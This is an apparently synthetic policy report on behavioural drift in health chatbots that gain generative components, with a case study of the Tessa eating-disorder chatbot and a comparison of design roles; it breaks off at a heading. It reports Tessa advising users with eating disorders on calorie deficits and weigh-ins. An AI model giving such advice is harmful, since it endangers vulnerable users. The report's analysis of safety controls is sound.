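# Governing Behavioural Drift When Health Chatbots Gain Generative Components

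## Scripted chatbots, generative chatbots and the rules for medical devices

Health chatbots are computer programs that talk with people about their health, usually by text. Some take a patient through exercises from a talking therapy, and others answer questions about symptoms or medicines. The review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes how the early mental-health chatbots, including Woebot and Tess, ran on decision trees and dialogue written by clinicians. A rule-based chatbot like these can send only replies that people wrote and approved in advance. It chooses among them using fixed rules, often with the help of a classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories.

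Manufacturers have since begun to add generative components to such products. These components use a language model to compose new text, and usually run on a foundation model, a general-purpose language model that another company supplies. Wysa, a mental-health chatbot that started out rule-based, now combines rules with generative components, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*. A well-known failure is Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took down in 2023, as CBS News reported.

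A manufacturer tests a rule-based chatbot, a regulator may authorise it, and people start to use it. If the product then gains a component that writes its own replies, the evidence from the old version no longer covers what users read. Responsibility may also be spread over several organisations. The manufacturer is the company legally responsible for a medical device, including changes to it. The deployer, often a charity or a health service, offers the chatbot to its own users, and the supplier provides the foundation model.

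### How a rule-based chatbot picks a reply

Woebot Health (2024), the company that made Woebot, explained its product with the example of a user who types "I'm worried my coworkers don't like me." A classifier assigns the sentence to one or more problem categories, such as relationships, sleep, money worries and symptoms of anxiety. The chatbot then names the categories (here stress or anxiety, plus a relationship problem) and asks the user whether that is right. If the user agrees, the program moves to the conversation that writers prepared for that problem. Other classifiers detect the user's mood, replies that ignore the question, and language that suggests a crisis. If they detect crisis language, the chatbot offers a list of helplines. Machine learning only helps choose what the chatbot says. Woebot Health explained elsewhere that writers composed every line and clinicians reviewed it,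 and that for clinical products the company also rated the lines on how closely they followed the treatment.

A scripted chatbot can still pick the wrong line. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) reports a two-week randomised trial, run in late 2023, in which 160 adults used either a rule-based Woebot or a version of the same product with generative elements. Users confirmed that the rule-based version had described their problem correctly in 178 of 258 cases (69%). In the other 80 cases it described the problem incorrectly, though in words that a clinician had approved. A reporter for Scientific American found the conversations with Woebot and Wysa prescriptive and flat.

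The rest of this report uses a fictional chatbot as its running example. The chatbot is rule-based, and its manufacturer offers it to adults with depression. It has 500 approved replies and handles 50,000 conversations a month. It has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a certificate for the European Union. The manufacturer now wants it to answer free-text questions with text from a third party's foundation model.

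Before that change, one clinician can check the wording of all 500 replies in about seventeen hours, at two minutes a reply. Checking that each reply appears at the right moment takes longer because the order of replies also matters, but a tester can at least list the branches.

### How a language model composes one

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of selecting from stored replies. It calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it reaches a token that marks the end. The probabilities come from patterns in the training data, most of it from the internet. A developer can shift them with a prompt (written instructions that accompany each user message) or with further training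 on chosen examples, but neither method guarantees particular wording.

A generative chatbot therefore has no fixed list of possible replies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a reply 50 tokens long has 50,000⁵⁰ possible forms, roughly 10²³⁵. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible replies than anyone could read. The Woebot trial shows how much filters can help and where their limits are. The generative version screened every message for concerning or off-topic content before the language model received it, and checked every reply against a list of banned words and formatting rules. It described users' problems correctly in 286 of 292 cases, or 98%. The researchers then read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, offered a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question.

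They did find four unwanted replies. Three were in Spanish, to a user who wrote in Spanish. The fourth went to someone who had said only that they felt hungover, and told them that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories." No writer had composed that sentence, and no rule prohibited it. The trial is encouraging evidence for filters, but the company was testing its own product, the conversations were tightly structured, and the sample was small. At one generated reply per conversation, the fictional chatbot would exceed 2,207 replies in under a day and a half.

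The same question can also get different answers, because the program draws each token at random, weighted by probability. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, which favours the most likely token. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's advisers, notes that slightly different phrasing of a request can also produce a different response. Testing can therefore miss harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to some question one time in 200, a tester who asks that question ten times will see only harmless answers about 95% of the time.

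Generative chatbots also complicate the regulatory term "locked". FDA's glossary defines a locked model as one that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. A manufacturer can meet the second condition by freezing the version of its foundation model (version pinning), but the model can still give different outputs for the same input.

Long conversations are a further problem because the model normally receives the conversation so far at each turn, including its own replies, so an early digression affects the replies that follow. A user of the fictional chatbot might ask about poor sleep, then about whether antidepressants cause it, then about skipping a dose. Each step is small, but the last is a request for medical advice that the manufacturer never meant the product to give. FDA has raised the same concern about conversations that shift towards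 recommendations or instructions, according to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). There is little research on this. The review *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* cites tests in which leading models showed substantial gaps in consistency and safety, above all in follow-up over several turns. Those tests used benchmark tasks, though, and patients in open conversation may behave quite differently.

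### Behavioural drift and its causes

Behavioural drift is a change in a deployed chatbot's replies that nobody evaluated before it reached users. If the fictional manufacturer properly tests its generative component before releasing it, the resulting change in replies is not drift, even though it is large. Drift has three causes, which differ in who makes the change.

In an **upgrade**, the manufacturer, or a vendor working for it, changes the product. Adding a generative component is the largest such change, but Hall Render's list of things that can change after release also includes prompts, filters, the user interface, and how the product looks up documents for the model to use. A one-line edit to a prompt can affect every reply.

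A chatbot's replies can change when the supplier of its foundation model replaces or retrains the model, even if the manufacturer has changed nothing. FDA compared this with older off-the-shelf software, where the manufacturer gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety. Suppliers also retire models. The generative version of Woebot ran mainly on text-davinci-003, which its supplier has since withdrawn.

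**A change in use.** Here neither company changes anything, but the product's users or their habits change. For example, teenagers start using a product meant for adults, or people start using a ten-minute exercise for company all evening. This can happen with a rule-based chatbot too, but at worst it gives an approved reply in the wrong context. A generative component can respond to unfamiliar messages with kinds of text that no tester saw.

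Machine-learning papers often use "drift" only for changing data. FDA's glossary defines "data drift" as a change over time in the inputs that a deployed model receives. Its examples include changing patient demographics and disease trends. Data drift corresponds roughly to a change in use. A supplier's update does not count as drift in this narrower sense, so a study that found no drift may have looked only at what users typed.

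The cause of drift also matters legally. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, the device specialist Adrienne Lenz (2026) points out that US quality rules require manufacturers to verify a device again when they change its design after release, but that generative products may drift without any discrete modification. An upgrade gives the manufacturer an obvious moment to retest, but a supplier's unannounced update may not, and a gradual change in use does not.

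### What device law requires

Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends first on its intended use, meaning the medical purpose and users for which the manufacturer offers it. Containing AI does not make it one. In the United States, a product is a device if its intended use is, among other things, to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent disease. Regulators can infer that intent from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. The fictional chatbot is plainly a device because it treats depression, while an app that encourages healthy habits, with no link to any disease, generally is not.

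A device's risk class depends on both its intended use and its technology. FDA has three classes, with stricter controls for higher risk, and the class largely determines which authorisation a manufacturer needs before it can sell the device. High-risk devices go through premarket approval, the most demanding route. Most low-to-moderate-risk devices go through the 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no equivalent product exists, the manufacturer can file a De Novo request instead. The lowest-risk devices are generally exempt from review. The fictional chatbot holds a 510(k) clearance.

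Beyond authorisation, the law requires manufacturers to run a quality system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and changing a product and for handling complaints. Once a device is on sale, US manufacturers must report to FDA deaths and serious injuries it may have caused, as well as certain corrections and removals. FDA can add special controls for some devices in Class II, the middle class. It has suggested that for generative devices these might include monitoring after release, or a duty to notify when the device does not perform as intended.

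The European Union has no central agency that clears devices as the FDA does. It sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. For anything above Class I, and for a few Class I products, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The notified body audits the quality system and examines the technical documentation. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product, monitors it on the market and reports serious incidents to national authorities. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) registers devices, receives incident reports and can order a product off the market, while separate approved bodies issue certificates. Great Britain still accepts many devices that carry the CE mark.

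Regulators in all of these systems have little experience with products like the one the fictional manufacturer has in mind. A US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none with a generative component.

### The FDA discussion paper of August 2026

FDA set out its thinking on 18 August 2026 in a press release and a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It had already consulted its digital health advisers on the subject in November 2024 and November 2025. FDA wrote the paper because of the same problem the fictional manufacturer faces. Testers traditionally run software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but for generative devices "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large," according to a passage quoted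 in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

The paper contains 26 questions for the public about risk assessment (including a possible two-axis framework), evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale, foundation models, and systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA left open whether its existing legal powers would cover the ideas in it. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, after the FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

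Formal policy could take a while. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes how FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance only years later. In practice, FDA moved faster, accepting its first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them. In these plans, a manufacturer lists future changes, with their tests and limits, for approval in advance. Covington also notes that the new discussion paper does not say which generative functions count as devices, or how its risk framework relates to Classes I to III. A manufacturer that wants to add a generative component now has to work under existing law, but can use the discussion paper to anticipate what FDA's reviewers may ask.

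## How the Tessa eating-disorder chatbot changed and was withdrawn

Tessa was a rule-based chatbot, tested in a randomised trial, that gained a generative component while people were using it. The fictional manufacturer is planning the same change. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, Stanford and other universities wrote Tessa's content, and X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, supplied and ran the software. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, deployed Tessa on its website in February 2022 and took it down on 30 May 2023. Most of the public evidence about the months in between comes from press interviews, in which the parties contradicted each other.

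### Body Positive and its script

Tessa delivered Body Positive, a prevention programme that the researchers adapted from Student Bodies, an online course based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Student Bodies worked better when a human moderator encouraged the users, but moderators spent more than 45 minutes on each participant, according to the medical news site MDedge. A chatbot could provide some of that encouragement for much less money. The researchers wrote an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, healthy eating and bingeing for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one.

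Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) reported in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* that 2,409 users sent Tessa 52,129 comments between September 2019 and May 2020. From December 2019, seven members of the team read the transcripts every month. The most common problem was that Tessa could not handle answers its writers had not foreseen. Many prompts had only one cheerful reply, whatever the user wrote. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user answered "Don't eat", and the scripted reply invited the user to give themselves a pat on the back for their hard work. Another user recalled feeling best about her body when she was underweight, and Tessa praised her for recognising a moment of confidence.

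Tessa also had less dangerous faults, such as failing to answer questions or interpreting words too literally. One user wrote that negative conversations were "only hurting myself", which set off the suicide check, and the program then looped until the user gave up. A reminder message that the team added in January 2020 also stopped users from unsubscribing.

The researchers replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and used a classifier that detects whether a comment is positive or negative to choose between replies. For questions outside the script, they wrote replies saying that Tessa had no good answer and steering the user back to the programme. From 10 March 2020 they checked a further 26,305 lines of user comments and found only "several minor errors". They gave no overall percentage of inappropriate replies, and their reviewers judged replies without a scoring rubric, so the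 error rate of the early script is unknown. The reading took the whole team at most 60 hours over six months. Chan and colleagues recommended continuing such reviews even after developers consider a chatbot finished, because any later change can introduce new faults.

### The randomised trial

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 352 of them the chatbot, put 348 on a waiting list, and followed both groups for six months. Concern about weight and shape fell about a fifth of a standard deviation further in the chatbot group at three months (d = −0.20) and at six (d = −0.19), which are small effects by the usual convention. Overall eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with the chatbot at three months (d = −0.29), but not at six. The groups did not differ in depression,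 anxiety, or acceptance of thinness as an ideal.

The result on onset was more striking. The odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.37 times as high in the chatbot group as on the waiting list at three months (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 4.11) and 2.13 times as high at six months (1.26 to 3.59). Odds ratios can make a difference look larger than it is. For example, if 90% of the waiting list had stayed free of an eating disorder, a ratio of 2.13 would mean that about 95% of the chatbot group had too.

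Evelyn Attia, a Columbia psychiatrist who sat on NEDA's research advisory council, told MDedge that the design was "very preliminary", because comparing the chatbot with a waiting list cannot show whether it is better than another intervention. NEDA had also helped to fund the study. Still, few mental-health chatbots had this much evidence in 2021. All of it came from testing fixed conversations, sent in a fixed order to women who did not yet have an eating disorder.

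### Launch, upgrade and first complaint in 2022

NEDA launched Tessa about two months after the trial appeared online. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the Washington University psychologist who led the trial, told MDedge it was the fastest move from research to practice she had ever seen. MDedge reported a plan to offer Tessa to people who screened positive for an eating disorder as well as to those at high risk, but The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reported that NEDA offered it only to at-risk visitors. That limit was hard to enforce on an open website.

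Later in 2022 Cass added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that this "systems upgrade" included an "enhanced question and answer feature", according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could now write new answers. Tessa had previously handled questions poorly, and in 2020 the researchers had added replies admitting that it didn't know the answer. If the feature worked as Rauws described it, a user who would once have received one of those replies could now get an answer that no clinician had read.

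Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that Cass had restricted the feature to authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers. Those precautions suit a general health service better than an eating-disorder charity, because ordinary weight-loss advice can harm someone with anorexia even when it comes from an authoritative source.

In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs an eating-disorder association in Massachusetts, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa advised her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with "healthy" ones such as fruit. She saw this as the diet thinking that eating-disorder clinicians try to undo. NEDA passed the screenshots on, and the text soon disappeared from the chatbot.

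### From the early-2023 incident to the shutdown

Rauws said a similar event occurred early in 2023, this time in the generative feature. By his account, NEDA notified Cass of an answer that fell outside its guidelines, and Cass dealt with it right away. He declined to give details, citing the user's privacy. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said she did not know which incident he meant.

Meanwhile, NEDA was closing its telephone and text helpline, which was run by six paid employees and about 200 volunteers. On 31 March 2023 it told the volunteers that it would pivot to "AI-assisted technology", and it named Tessa. Thompson later denied that Tessa was a replacement. NPR reported the closure on 24 May, and many curious people visited Tessa over the following holiday weekend. Thompson said the traffic reached 25,000 messages, a 600% increase.

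Sharon Maxwell, an eating-disorder consultant who had long had an eating disorder herself, was one of those visitors. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, then asked for healthy-eating tips, and then whether she could lose weight safely without triggering her disorder. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* gives the wording of her questions, none of which was a trick. Over 35 minutes, Tessa recommended a daily calorie deficit, losing one to two pounds a week, calorie tracking and regular weigh-ins. Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* (2023) reported that it also suggested she measure her body fat with calipers.

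Maxwell posted about the exchange on Instagram on 29 May. Sarah Chase, NEDA's vice president of communications, publicly called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie", then apologised and deleted her comments after Maxwell sent the screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) describes how Alexis Conason, a psychologist, tried Tessa herself and got the same weight-loss advice. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, NEDA took Tessa offline and promised a complete investigation.

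Thompson said Cass had found about 25 unhealthy messages among the weekend's 25,000, or 0.1%, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). In an email to VentureBeat, she blamed part of the surge on "bad actors trying to trick Tessa". The percentage makes the problem look smaller than it was because it counts messages, including those that users typed, while the harm comes from conversations. Nobody has published the average length of a conversation, but if it was 20 messages, the 25 bad replies could have reached 2% of the 1,250 conversations. Cass also did the counting itself and did not publish its criteria. In a similar volume of text in 2020, the researchers had found a handful of errors, all of them minor, though those users were not testing the chatbot for faults.

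### The competing accounts

Cass and NEDA disagree about whether NEDA had permitted the upgrade. Rauws said it was part of NEDA's contract. Thompson said NEDA never heard about the change and "would not have approved" it. Both statements could be true, since a contract can allow a vendor to update its platform without requiring it to announce each update. Outsiders cannot judge without seeing the contract. NEDA did not pay for the service, which may help explain why neither side watched it closely.

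The origin of the "healthy snacks" reply is also in dispute. Rauws said it was part of Tessa's "pre-scripted language" and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said that her team had not written it and that it was never part of the rule-based programme. They could both be right if the reply was a scripted line from Cass's general library, though nobody has confirmed this. Tessa ran on Cass's general platform, which had its own scripted modules, and in 2020 some of these interrupted Body Positive until the researchers switched off all but the essential ones.

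The evidence about the weight-loss advice in May 2023 is better. Fitzsimmons-Craft first told WIRED that she did not know how the advice had got into the chatbot (*An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice*, 2023). After reading Maxwell's exchange, she concluded that a bug or a newly enabled feature had allowed "some ChatGPT-like functionality" (WMAR, *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*, 2023). Rauws at first would not say whether Tessa had generative features. The following week he confirmed the 2022 upgrade and defended its AI-generated answers, saying that they carried disclaimers and that Tessa had recommended seeing a healthcare provider in the weight-loss case. That comes close to admitting that the generative feature wrote the advice. Thompson told WMAR that NEDA had found an underlying issue, but did not name it.

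The operator attributed the early-2023 reply to the generative feature, and the May replies very probably came from it too. The October reply may well have been scripted. Later papers often don't distinguish between these replies. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, for instance, attributes the harmful advice to Tessa's new generative feature. No public investigation has settled where the replies came from. Ostroff thought that whether a reply was scripted or generated made no difference to the person reading it, and she is surely right. But the difference matters a good deal for preventing a repeat, because removing the generative feature would not have removed a bad script.

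### The missing controls

Whatever Tessa's status under medical device law, four ordinary controls seem to have been missing: notice of the change, the deployer's approval of it, a retest, and analysis of complaints.

The evidence on whether Cass told NEDA about the generative component is mostly NEDA's own account, but NEDA's staff behaved as if they did not know. Chase told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script", and she would hardly have accused Maxwell of lying if she had known that the chatbot could write its own replies. Fitzsimmons-Craft was also still describing Tessa to reporters as a chatbot with a limited set of prewritten responses. Cass may still have told someone at NEDA who did not pass the message on.

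Thompson said that NEDA never authorised the upgrade. Rauws cited the contract in response but did not point to any occasion when NEDA had agreed to the feature. Nobody has suggested that the researchers approved it either, and Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in Tessa's development.

Rauws described safeguards and said that the feature had performed well in most cases, but he named no evaluation of it on people at risk of eating disorders. Thompson promised to keep Tessa offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content, which also suggests that nobody had revalidated it after the upgrade. Maxwell's questions were so plain that a modest test might have caught the problem, though testers would have had to repeat it because similar messages could get different replies. Gizmodo's reporters typed "I hate my body" before the shutdown and got no useful response, while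 Conason wrote much the same thing and received weight-loss advice.

The trial validated the scripted version of Tessa, but the advice that led to the 2023 suspension appeared after Cass had changed the chatbot. The commentary *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence* nonetheless presents the suspension as evidence that flaws can occur despite validation in randomised trials. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, drew the better lesson, that nobody can assume a chatbot's results will still hold after a software upgrade.

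Cass handled complaints one at a time, treating each bad reply as an isolated text to delete. Rauws said the company could fix a flaw in less than an hour once users pointed it out. Cass received reports in October 2022 and early 2023, and at least the first concerned diet advice. Two complaints among some 5,000 users would not have proved a pattern, but they gave Cass and NEDA a reason to check what else Tessa was saying about food. NEDA does not seem to have kept track of complaints either. The Wall Street Journal reported that 5,200 people had used Tessa before the holiday weekend without complaints to the charity, which contradicts Ostroff's screenshots. In their interviews, none of the parties mentioned anyone continuing the monthly transcript reading of 2020, which had taken about ten hours a month.

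### How eating-disorder researchers responded

Sharp, Torous and West asked developers to be as open about faulty software as researchers should be about negative trial results. They also asked whether the same AI was putting users of other health services at risk, a fair question given that Cass had upgraded several chatbots. Their claim that Tessa was never truly rule-based is less convincing. They cite its use of an AI algorithm to judge the tone of comments, and its reply to a self-critical user, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" But a person wrote that reply in advance, and the researchers added the algorithm to stop Tessa sending it to self-critical users.

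NEDA said it would bring Tessa back only with the original rule-based approach. Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* that, as far as they knew, Tessa had not returned to public use as of July 2026. They evaluated JEM, a rule-based chatbot on the websites of an Australian university and a Canadian charity. If JEM cannot match a message to a prepared answer, it says it is "just a simple bot", points to its buttons and lists crisis services. Users reported no adverse events over six months in each country, and the 230 who completed the survey were mostly satisfied. This is weak evidence on safety because the respondents were volunteers and the study had no control group.

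ED ESSI, another rule-based chatbot, guides people on treatment waiting lists through a single 30-minute session. Health professionals and people who had recovered from eating disorders helped design it and judged prewritten replies the safest approach. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a small controlled trial that assigned 30 people to the chatbot and 30 to information sheets on the same topics. Eating-disorder symptoms fell more in the chatbot group over three months, and 28 people in that group entered treatment when a place came up, compared with 21 in the information-sheet group.

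Tessa's lead researcher, Fitzsimmons-Craft, has also stayed with scripts. She and her colleagues have a $3.7 million grant from the US National Institutes of Health for a chatbot that is "not generative AI at this stage", according to WashU's *Eating disorder chat tool could improve access to care*. The trial listing on Syfrah (2025) gives a start date of March 2026 and a target of 800 adults, whom the team will assign to 16 groups to test every combination of four parts of the programme. A separate trial with 400 adolescents adapts the team's existing prevention chatbot, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adolescent Chatbot (EMBody)*. Both studies run on Wysa's platform, so the scripts again depend on a company whose wider product now includes generative components.

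Other groups have moved towards language models. *Collective Voice* (2025) describes RecoveryTeller, a chatbot that uses one to play a mentor who has recovered from an eating disorder. In *From Skepticism to Support*, Jacobson, Lampe and Fitzsimmons-Craft (2025) argue for specialised AI systems developed by experts, since general-purpose AI often produces harmful content in response to prompts about eating disorders. Clinical supervision is another way to limit the risk. *Developing an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot for Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025) registers a study of an AI-powered chatbot for exposure therapy, in which patients gradually face what they fear, in this case weight gain. Patients will use the chatbot only as a supplement during their first six weeks in a partial hospitalisation programme, and the researchers will assess them every two weeks.

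## Choosing what the generative component may do

Cass let Tessa's generative component answer users' questions in new words. A manufacturer can give a language model a much narrower task. The table lists five such tasks, starting with the one that changes the chatbot's behaviour least.

| Role | What the model receives | What the user receives | Old test results that still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
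| Understanding | The message and a list of labels | An approved reply, which the old rules pick from the model's label | The wording of every reply and the branch after each label |
| Choosing | The conversation and a set of approved replies | One approved reply, word for word | The wording only |
| Rephrasing | An approved reply and the user's message | The same content in new words | Which reply belongs at which point |
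| Answering from documents | A question and passages from approved documents | A new answer based on those passages | Those for the parts that stay scripted |
| Composing freely | The conversation and written instructions | Any text that passes the filters | Those for the parts that stay scripted, if users still reach them |

### The case for generation

Scripted chatbots often misunderstand people. In the Woebot trial, the scripted chatbot got 31% of its descriptions of users' problems wrong, compared with 2% for the generative one. If each of the fictional chatbot's 50,000 monthly conversations contained one such description, those rates would mean about 15,500 wrong descriptions a month now and about 1,000 with a generative component.

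Suppose a user writes, "Can't sleep since my tablets went up. OK to skip tonight's?" The current classifier picks up the word "sleep", and the chatbot offers a breathing exercise, which is harmless but doesn't answer the question.

It is less clear that scripted chatbots lose users. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* makes the usual argument that self-help tools tend to offer everyone the same material and that patients who engage with exercises between sessions do better. Yet over two weeks, people using the scripted Woebot averaged more sessions than those using the generative one (12.7 against 10.7) and exchanged more messages, though some of the extra messages may have been attempts to clear up misunderstandings. Satisfaction was almost identical. JEM, the scripted eating-disorder chatbot, also does well without generation, with 92% of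 respondents to Sharp and colleagues' survey having found the information they wanted.

Therabot, a chatbot that composes its own replies, has the strongest clinical results. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a randomised trial in which Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders with effect sizes of 0.63 to 0.90. Tessa's effect sizes were 0.2 to 0.3. But clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies, and Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 21 generative products in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, still call for trials that compare generative chatbots with rule-based ones.

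### FDA's two axes of risk

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests placing each function of a generative device on a grid with two axes. The first axis is how independently the function acts. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by the consultancy Innolitics, gives four levels: information that does not direct the user (such as a cardiovascular risk score), information that directs action (such as telling someone to seek emergency care), action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid. Advice on adjusting insulin, or on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, is high on the grid, even though the software only supplies information.

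FDA treats the difference between informing and directing as a matter of degree. Hall Render explains that an output can become more directive by becoming more specific or more personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. If the fictional chatbot replied that one missed tablet would do no harm but that the user should talk to a doctor, most people would act on the answer before any appointment. By contrast, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile*, an analysis of chatbot design under EU law, conclude that suggesting a visit to a clinician, with no advice attached, does not by itself give a chatbot a medical purpose.

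Two features of the fictional chatbot may raise its risk. The first is that its users are patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering whether patient-facing functions carry more risk because patients are less able to judge whether an output is reliable. The second is that its conversations can run long, and one that starts with general information can end in instructions. A manufacturer that rates each reply separately would miss this shift, so FDA's paper looks at how whole conversations could realistically develop. The paper also counts both too little and too much escalation as errors. Failing to send someone to emergency care may delay treatment, while sending everybody there causes anxiety, wastes resources and leads users to stop trusting the chatbot.

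The grid is only a proposal, and Covington points out that FDA has not said how much scrutiny each region would attract. The grid also has no axis for how likely an error is, so a scripted reply and a freely composed one that give the same advice sit in the same place. In practice, the subjects a chatbot may discuss largely determine how serious an error could be, and the model's role limits how far a reply can move from informing users towards directing them.

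### Understanding the message

One option is to have the language model only sort messages, so that users never read anything it writes. *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) tests this on Lilobot, a scripted program that plays a bullied child so that helpline volunteers can practise. The system compares each message with more than 2,000 labelled examples, gives the closest ones to a language model, and asks it for the matching label or "unknown". It recognised all 14 intentions in 12 test messages, compared with 12 for the old classifier and 13 for the median human coder. The test was tiny, and volunteers in training probably write more predictably than distressed patients.

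In the fictional chatbot, the model would label the question about tablets as a question about medicines. The old rules would then send an approved reply saying that the chatbot cannot advise on medicines and that a pharmacist can. The user would still get no answer, but the refusal would fit the question. The chatbot's position on FDA's grid hardly changes, because it can still send only the same 500 replies along the same branches. The manufacturer has to measure again how often messages reach the right branch. According to Innolitics, FDA cleared a device called UpDoc in December 2025 that follows a similar principle, with a language model handling the conversation and a fixed protocol making the decisions. The health department's later statement that FDA had authorised no generative device evidently leaves UpDoc out.

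If the chatbot asks users to confirm its understanding, as Woebot did, the manufacturer can spot misread messages fairly easily by counting how often users say no. A missed crisis produces no such signal, because someone who hints at suicide and receives a sleep exercise may simply close the app. The manufacturer should therefore keep the old crisis classifier running alongside the new model and offer helplines if either one raises an alarm, even though this will cause more false alarms.

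### Choosing among approved replies

If the model picks the reply, the old rules no longer control the order of the conversation. The fictional chatbot's 500 replies can follow one another in 250,000 ordered pairs, and checking them all at two minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours.

A reply that is harmless in one context can cause harm in another. Suppose one of the 500 replies reads "It's fine to take a break when it all feels too much", and its writer meant a break from the exercises. Sent in answer to the question about tablets, it gives the user permission to skip the dose. On FDA's grid, the same words now count as directing action with a medicine instead of as encouragement. Tessa's script produced this kind of mistake when it congratulated a user whose goal was not to eat.

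These failures are hard to find afterwards because every reply in the log uses wording that a clinician approved. A search for bad wording finds nothing, so reviewers have to read each reply together with the message before it. The manufacturer can reduce the risk by letting the model choose only among replies that the old rules would allow at that point, or choose none. TeaBot, one of the chatbots in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, abstains in a similar way when its confidence is low. However, a narrower choice reduces the chatbot's advantage over one whose only improvement is in understanding messages. A wide choice mainly helps users who change the subject, because they can reach a relevant exercise without going back through the menus.

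### Rephrasing approved replies

A model that rephrases stock replies can make them refer to what the user has just written. Al Owayyed and colleagues also tried this, giving the model four approved examples for each reply and asking for something similar in tone and structure. Four coders gave the language model's texts an average rating of 6.30 out of 7 and the human-written ones 6.28. The coders agreed poorly with one another and most scores were near the top of the scale, so the test was unlikely to detect a difference. In a second experiment, 37 people found the version with the language model more believable than the scripted one and liked it better. That version also wrote its own reply when it could not match a message, so rewording may not fully explain these results.

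Rewording an approved message can change its meaning. The fictional chatbot's approved line might be "Please don't change how you take your medicine without asking the person who prescribed it." A friendlier version, "It's worth checking with your doctor before you make any big changes to your medicine," sounds equivalent, but few people would call skipping one tablet a big change. Users cannot notice the error because they never saw the original.

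If the generative component only rephrases approved replies, the manufacturer can use software to check each reworded reply against its original, and the chatbot can send the original if the check fails. That makes rephrasing safer than the two roles below. But it also replaces wording that clinicians have checked, mostly to add warmth, which seems a poor reason to change any sentence about medicines or self-harm. Rephrasing makes more sense for greetings and for acknowledging what the user has said.

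### Answering from approved documents

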